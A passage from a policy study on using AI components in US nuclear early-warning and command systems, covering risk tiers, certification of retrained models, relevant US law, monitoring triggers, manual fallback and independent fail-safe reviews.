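Hays's January 2026 study includes an illustrative table of AI uses by risk. This is a shortened version:

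| Risk | Possible effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Catastrophic or irreversible | Strikes without human authorisation, launch-on-warning decisions driven by opaque models, crisis advice that people treat as authoritative under time pressure |
| Medium | Worse decisions, more errors or instability | Rerouting communications in a way that bypasses key people, help with targeting, choosing which information leaders see first |
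| Low | Limited direct consequences | Monitoring sensors and links, predicting maintenance needs, training simulators |

The top row is the least controversial. Hruby and Miller also judged in 2021 that states should avoid automated retaliation. The track-screening component is harder to place. A version that sorts tracks resembles the medium-risk use of choosing what people see first, while a version that labels them could become high-risk if a hurried crew treated the label as an order. Hays ranks some uses partly by how people respond to them, so a change in procedure could move a program up a row even if its code stayed the same.

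The bottom row depends heavily on what counts as "direct". A program that only monitors whether a radar is working can still affect how the crew weighs a warning. In the earlier example, the likelihood ratio fell from 990 to about 10 when a radar that should have seen the missile detected nothing. The crew would lower the ratio only if the display showed that the radar was working. If the program reported a failed radar as working during a real attack, the crew would undervalue the evidence by a factor of about 100.

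Maintenance software can do similar damage. If a satellite and a radar are each out of service 1 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both are out at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. A program that saved money by scheduling their maintenance together could raise that to nearly 88 hours. Training simulators are also a risk, though they look harmless. Test data caused the false alarm of November 1979.

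The ranking therefore holds for a tool used on its own, but not always for one whose output feeds into a more serious decision. A stricter rule would give each tool the risk level of the most serious decision that its wrong output could change before anyone noticed. Most routine support tools would not become high-risk under this rule, because staff would notice an overheated radar building or a missing spare part long before it affected a warning.

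Crews can also start using a tool for a new job without any decision by its owners. A crew that receives sorted tracks may start to treat the top one as the likely attack and stop opening the others, which turns sorting into labelling. To prevent this, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a summary of a February roundtable, recommends "firebreaks", under which a support tool could take on a riskier function only after a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation. For the sorting version, the change would be visible early in the logs as a fall in the share of lower-ranked tracks that crews open.

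### Certification of changing software

Nuclear surety is the American term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. The Pentagon's published standards have long called for measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, to stop anyone arming or launching a weapon inadvertently or without a valid order, and to keep the weapons secure. Certification is an official finding that something is fit for its nuclear role. In the Air Force it covers people and procedures as well as equipment and software. The detailed rules for NC3 are classified, so outsiders don't know what evidence a learned model would need for certification.

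Certification suits equipment that stays the same. If certification took nine months and engineers retrained the track-screening component every month, the crew would have to use either a model nine versions behind or an uncertified one. Officials could approve some narrow changes in advance, such as a correction for an ageing detector. Retraining is different because it can change which tracks the component mislabels.

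Commercial suppliers make the problem harder. Under Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, its departments are to look first at existing, open-source and commercial products, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules also require people to approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions, and software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. That record would help an assessor trace a change in the component's code, but it would not necessarily show what data a supplier's model was trained on.

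A supplier may also object to how its product is used. In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over issues including the use of Anthropic's Claude model in fully autonomous weapons. The owners of a warning component would need a contract that let them keep running the certified version if the supplier withdrew it. They would also need to vet the supplier's engineers, who could have more influence over the labels than the crew does. Ankit Panda, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, argues for widening the Personnel Reliability Program, which vets Americans with nuclear duties, as AI spreads into command systems.

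Uncertified sensors create a less obvious gap. Suppose the component uses data from a certified warning satellite and extra context from an uncertified commercial one. Engineers can run the component on 1,000 stored tracks with and without the commercial data. If eight labels change, the commercial satellite has become part of the warning system, and the owners must certify or disconnect it.

### What American law requires

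Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 has two parts (U.S. Congress, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The first is a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion. It describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and improve the modelling of weapons, but urges care not to make critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

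The second part makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three ways this could happen: through the functioning of weapons, through the validation of messages from command authorities, or by weakening the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. The section contains no ban, test, reporting duty or penalty. An early-warning component that mislabelled tracks would not clearly violate the policy, because only the first part mentions early warning, as an opportunity.

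*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by the campaign group Encode, claims that the section Encode helped develop "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making. This claim is too strong because the policy's main verb is "should".

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets on its own once activated. The track-screening component does not attack anything, so it falls outside that definition, even though the Air Force officially classifies NC3 as a weapon system.

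For weapons, the directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the version before 2023 required proposals for autonomous weapons to pass a demanding review by senior officials, unless they qualified for an exemption, but did not ban such weapons or require a human in the loop.

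The directive may soon change. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to speed up its use of AI and to update the directive within 90 days. The 90 days were still running on 24 July, so they ended by late October, but no new version seems to have become public by late November.

LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Congress has also required the Pentagon, in the fiscal 2026 defence act, to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. A general framework could supply useful tests, but the Federation of American Scientists warns against assuming that it would be strict enough for nuclear systems. A Senate bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to execute a nuclear launch or detonation, according to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The bill is not law, and it would not cover a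 program that only labels tracks. The fiscal 2027 defence act could still add rules. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress had not passed it by 17 November.

A warning component could satisfy both section 1638 and Directive 3000.09 without anyone having measured its error rates, so an assessor can't treat legal compliance as evidence of reliability.

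### Running the component after acceptance

Acceptance should apply to one frozen version of the model, with its threshold, display and crew procedures. The model should not learn while in service. Engineers can collect changes and release them together, after running the new version silently beside the current one for a period.

Freezing the component delays its coverage of new missiles. If updates came every six months and each needed three months of testing, a missile that appeared just after the cut-off for one update might not be covered for nine months. Until then, the component should show "no assessment" for tracks from the affected launch sites, so that the crew knows to judge them unaided.

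Monitoring needs triggers that engineers set beforehand. If the component normally raises one false alarm a day, it would raise 14 or more in a week by chance about once in 18 months. If the true rate tripled, the count would reach 14 in about 96 per cent of weeks. A lower trigger would catch smaller changes, but engineers would also investigate more faults that don't exist.

| Failure sign | Step |
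|---|---|
| The running software's fingerprint differs from that of the accepted version | Hide the labels at once and work manually |
| 14 or more false alarms in a week | Look for the cause and retest |
| The component misses a stored test launch that it used to catch | Hide the labels until engineers explain the miss |
| A new missile, launch site or satellite update | Show "no assessment" for affected tracks, then retest |
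| Crews accept more than 30 per cent of planted wrong labels | Retrain them, and return to sorting if the rate stays high |
| Crews can't meet their deadlines without the component | Add staff and practice |
| The same serious fault returns after repair | Withdraw the component |

For each track, the log should record the model version, the inputs, the label, the crew's own judgement and what they did next.

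Manual fallback works only if the owners continue to fund it. A crew of four that spends 20 seconds on each track can check 60 tracks in five minutes. If the owners cut the crew to one because the component has reduced the workload, the same check takes 20 minutes, and the component becomes almost impossible to switch off. Crews should work some ordinary shifts without labels, perhaps one in ten, as well as practising during exercises. The owners also need to maintain the old program so that they can return to it.

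In a crisis, the officer in charge of the shift should be able to hide the labels immediately and without permission. The component would keep running and recording, and the tracks and direct sensor data would stay on the screen. A mistaken decision to hide the labels would then be easy to reverse, which matters if an attacker has planted false doubts about a sound component. A full shutdown should require an engineer's agreement, because it would also stop the recording.

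The labels should come back only after the shift officer and an engineer agree that the fault is gone. The other command posts need to know about each change, or they may interpret missing labels as an all-clear. Nobody should install an update or change the alarm threshold during the crisis, because the crew would then depend on an untested combination of software and settings.

### Fail-safe reviews

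Tests of one component can miss dangers that several programs create together, but a fail-safe review covers the whole nuclear system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* defines such reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic, and meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States has completed one, which Congress ordered in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022. Little about its findings is public, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it dealt with AI.

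In the September 2026 article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Isabelle Williams argues that every nuclear-armed state should hold reviews that cover AI. She says keeping a human in the loop is not enough if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if fast-moving events force them to. The relevant programs may also be outside nuclear command, in intelligence analysis or cyber operations. She adds that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

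Williams also questions three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. The argument is stronger for a language model that briefs leaders than for a fixed program that assigns one of two labels. Even if adequate testing is impossible, a review can list every AI program whose output reaches a nuclear decision and find where several of them rely on the same data or supplier. It could then recommend removing a program that nobody can test well enough.

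A list of a nuclear system's weak points would help an enemy, so most of a review must stay secret. Governments could still publish how many AI programs the reviewers examined, how many they rejected and how many of their recommendations are overdue. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for independent audits and for military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations. The public would have to trust the published figures, but legislators with security clearances could check them.

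Independent review is difficult because most people who know these systems well have worked for the organisations that run them. A team made up only of outsiders might miss problems that any operator would recognise. A mixed team could report directly to the head of government and the legislature, have its own access to the logs, and exclude anyone with a financial interest in the component. Its members would still share some habits of thought with the people they were reviewing.

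The expense of a review is a weaker objection than the delay. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of operating, sustaining and modernising American nuclear forces at nearly $1 trillion over a decade. A review that cost $50 million every five years would add about 0.01 per cent. Waiting for a review, however, could leave a worse system in service.

In the earlier comparison, a sound component would cut false warnings by 0.00015 a year. One with the poor interface and shared cause from the worked estimate would add about 0.0031 a year compared with the old program. Suppose these flaws would last five years without a review, and that delaying use by a year for a review would be sure to find them. Counting only false warnings, the delay would be worthwhile if the chance of those flaws was more than about 1 per cent. The chance would need to be higher if the review was less thorough,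 or if the component's main benefit was catching attacks that the old program missed.
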